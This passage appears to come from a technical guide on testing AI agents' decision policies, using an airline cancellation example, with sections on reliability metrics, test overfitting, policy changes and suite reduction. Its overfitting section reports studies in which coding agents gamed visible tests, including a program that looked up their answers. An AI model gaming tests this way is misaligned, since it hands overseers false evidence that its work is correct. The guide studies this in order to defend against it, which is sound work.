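Testers commonly summarise repeated runs in one of two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. Pass^k is the better measure for policies, since an airline can't choose the best of ten conversations. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of passing each run, independently of the others, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In a forbid test, a customer who asks ten times would therefore have about a 40 per cent chance of getting a cancellation that the policy forbids.

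For n runs with c successes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives this estimate, in which C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 19 successes in 20 runs, half of the groups of ten include the failure, so the estimate of pass^10 is 50 per cent. Raising the observed rate of 95 per cent to the tenth power gives 60 per cent, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. Both methods require each run to start from the same state. If the first run cancels a booking, the tester must restore it before the second.

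An average pass rate over many tests can't replace the pass^k of each test. One agent might always pass 19 of 20 tests and always fail the last, while another has a 95 per cent chance of passing each. Both average 95 per cent, but pass^10 is 95 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that differences in difficulty, a shared prompt and a shared cache can all make runs depend on one another.

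*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It covers 507 business workflow tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. If every task had been equally difficult, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (pass^20) would have been about 1 in 50,000, but its estimated pass^20 was 47 per cent. The model must therefore have been very reliable on nearly half the tasks and poor on many others. Kimi-K3 solved 94 per cent of tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 18 per cent.

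*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. If an agent never passes a policy test, the tester can start by checking the expected verdict and the test's input, as described for failed tests of generated rules. If the agent passes only sometimes, the tester can compare a successful run with a failed one to find the step where they diverge.

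### Policies fitted to the tests

A suite becomes less informative once someone has used it to correct the policy. The six hand-written airline tests involve bookings that are 20 or 30 hours old. A guard with a limit of 25 hours passes them all, and so does one that looks up the six cases in a table. Researchers in automatic program repair call this *patch overfitting*. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) describes a way to detect it by running additional tests after the repaired program passes the original ones.

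Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that write ordinary programs. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a model had to fix real software bugs. In 220 cases its code failed generated tests, and the model then rewrote the code while able to see those tests. The new code passed the generated tests in 22 cases, but in 14 of these it failed the hidden tests used to check whether the bug was fixed.

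*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 larger tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's score on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Letting agents revise their programs for longer didn't reliably reduce the gap. One program contained 2,900 lines that did little more than look up the answers to the visible tests.

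Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a sign that agents exploited the visible tests, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) says that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not proof of cheating. This seems right, since combining features is harder than building them separately. The policy is wrong either way, but hiding tests helps against a model that copies answers, while a model that misunderstood the policy needs a clearer text. The two problems can also occur together. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models gamed the tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous, although it included only nine such problems.

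The simplest remedy is to keep some cases hidden from whoever writes the policy. Hiding all of them can lead to worse results. When the model in the SWE-bench study received only pass-or-fail results, its code matched the generated tests less often, but slightly fewer programs passed the hidden tests. A tester can therefore show the developer one set of cases and keep another hidden for the final score. Once somebody has used a hidden case to fix the policy, it belongs in the visible set, and a new hidden case should replace it.

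A program can also produce new variants for each run by changing the customer's name, the wording and the age of the booking. These variants expose a guard that has memorised the six cases, but they reveal the 25-hour limit only if a new booking is between 24 and 25 hours old. The exact boundary tests should therefore stay in the suite.

Real incidents supply cases that nobody thought of. When a customer complains about a refusal, the tester can turn the facts into a scenario, ask the policy's owner for the verdict and add a second scenario to form a minimal pair. The pair guards against overcorrection. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a language model that repaired a program by adding six checks where one was enough. One of the extra checks made the program misread incomplete messages, but the program still passed its tests because none of them included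 such a message.

Complaints mostly reveal actions that the policy wrongly forbids, so somebody should also review a sample of the actions it allows. This is slow because violations are rare. In the example with 10,000 requests, eight of the 9,413 approvals are violations, or about one in 1,200. Reviewers can use their time better by starting with the approvals that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

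### When the policy changes

Suppose the airline extends the 24-hour limit to 48 hours. The change affects four of the six handwritten tests:

| Test | Facts | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours, no other ground | forbid | allow |
| 2 | 20 hours, no other ground | allow | allow |
| 3 | 30 hours, airline cancelled the flight | allow | allow, but now also because of the time |
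| 4 | 30 hours, insured and ill | allow | allow, but now also because of the time |
| 5 | 20 hours, not confirmed | forbid | forbid |
| 6 | 30 hours, insured, change of plans | forbid | allow |

Tests 1 and 6 need new verdicts. Tests 3 and 4 still pass, so they are easier to overlook, but they no longer test anything about cancelled flights or insurance. Changing 30 hours to 60 in all four restores their original verdicts and purposes. The boundary tests also have to move to 48 hours.

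A search for tests labelled with the time rule would find only test 2, which doesn't need to change. So after each edit, the tester should work out again which rule decides each case.

It helps to list the expected changes before running the new policy on the old suite. Here, tests 1 and 6 should fail and the other four should pass. If test 5 fails too, the edit has broken the confirmation rule. If test 1 still passes, the new limit hasn't taken effect. Copying the new policy's answers into the suite would hide either mistake.

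An agent can also change while its policy text stays the same, for example when its developer switches to a new language model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the model, prompts, tools and other settings with each run, so that testers can trace a change in the results to its cause.

### Finding every difference between two versions

Even an updated test suite shows only how an edit to the policy affects the tested cases. Margrave, the program behind Cirg, can list every request whose verdict has changed. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) explains how Margrave works.

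Margrave turns each version of a policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. It then combines the two diagrams so that each path ends in a pair of verdicts, such as "deny before, permit now". The paths where the verdicts differ describe every change. The comparison took two milliseconds for a conference-management policy with 50 yes-or-no variables.

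In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and mistakenly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave lists eight changes, all granting new access. Four involve students' official grades, which assistants shouldn't be able to view or assign. An administrator can notice this without writing any formal requirements. After the correction, the only remaining changes involve assistants and internal grades. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs*, a Margrave tutorial, shows how to check automatically that an edit leaves access to official grades unchanged.

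For the airline's new limit, the list should contain only confirmed customers who have no other ground and booked between 24 and 48 hours ago. If the developer also left out the brackets in "C and (H or A or I)", the list would include customers who hadn't confirmed.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a program that compares two versions of a set of Cedar rules. For each action and each type of user and resource, it reports whether the new version is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, which means that each version allows something the other doesn't. In its example, a photo-sharing service splits one rule into three, one of which forbids access to private photos. The program reports that the new version is less permissive, because the original rule let owners see their own private photos and the new prohibition overrides this.

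This program doesn't list the requests that changed. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes analyses that return one concrete example when two Cedar policies are not equivalent. The tester can ask the owner for the right verdict on that example and add both to the suite. To avoid getting only examples of the intended change, the tester can first add that change to the old version. For the airline, this means adding a rule that allows confirmed cancellations within 48 hours. If the result is still not equivalent to the new version, something else has changed.

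Torlak proves that these analyses find a difference whenever one exists, as long as the underlying solver is correct. AWS's production service is a separate program written in another language, so its developers compare it with the proven version on random inputs every day.

A tester can't list every difference between two language models, but can run both on the test suite and on recorded requests, then examine the cases where their verdicts differ. Running the old model twice first shows how many differences to expect from random variation alone.

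### Cutting a suite down

Larger test suites take longer to run, and their verdicts take longer to review. The access-control tools of the 2000s reduced this work by keeping a request only if it covered part of the policy that earlier requests had missed. *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Yu, 2006) measured what is lost by dropping the other requests, using three policies from Fedora, a system for managing digital content.

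| Policy | Requests before | Requests after | Mutants exposed before | Mutants exposed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apia-tighten | 200 | 4 | 10 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| demo-5 | 200 | 3 | 17 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| default | 1,000 | 10 | 41 of 51 | 29 of 51 |

The suites shrank by 98.5 per cent on average and exposed 19 per cent fewer mutants. Martin and colleagues consider this a relatively low loss, but on the largest policy the reduced suite missed 12 faults that the full one had caught. Deleting tests on the basis of coverage is therefore risky. Martin and Xie later cut other suites, including those from Cirg, by about 80 per cent, which reduced fault detection by only 2.5 per cent. Most of these suites started smaller, and the cuts were less drastic.

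Cutting tests is safer when the aim is only to choose between policies. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* for programs trained by reinforcement learning to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Each test was a race against one of 46 opponents. Their method looks for a few tests, and a weight for each, so that the combined score stays close to the score from the full set, even for the policies that are hardest to judge.

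The method most often chose two opponents. One won about half its races, which separated the stronger drivers from the weaker ones, while the other was weak and helped to identify the worst and the best drivers. These two races identified the same three strongest policies as all 46. An airline could use a short test like this to compare hundreds of versions of an agent during training. But two tests can't cover every clause, so the airline still has to run the full suite on the version it chooses.
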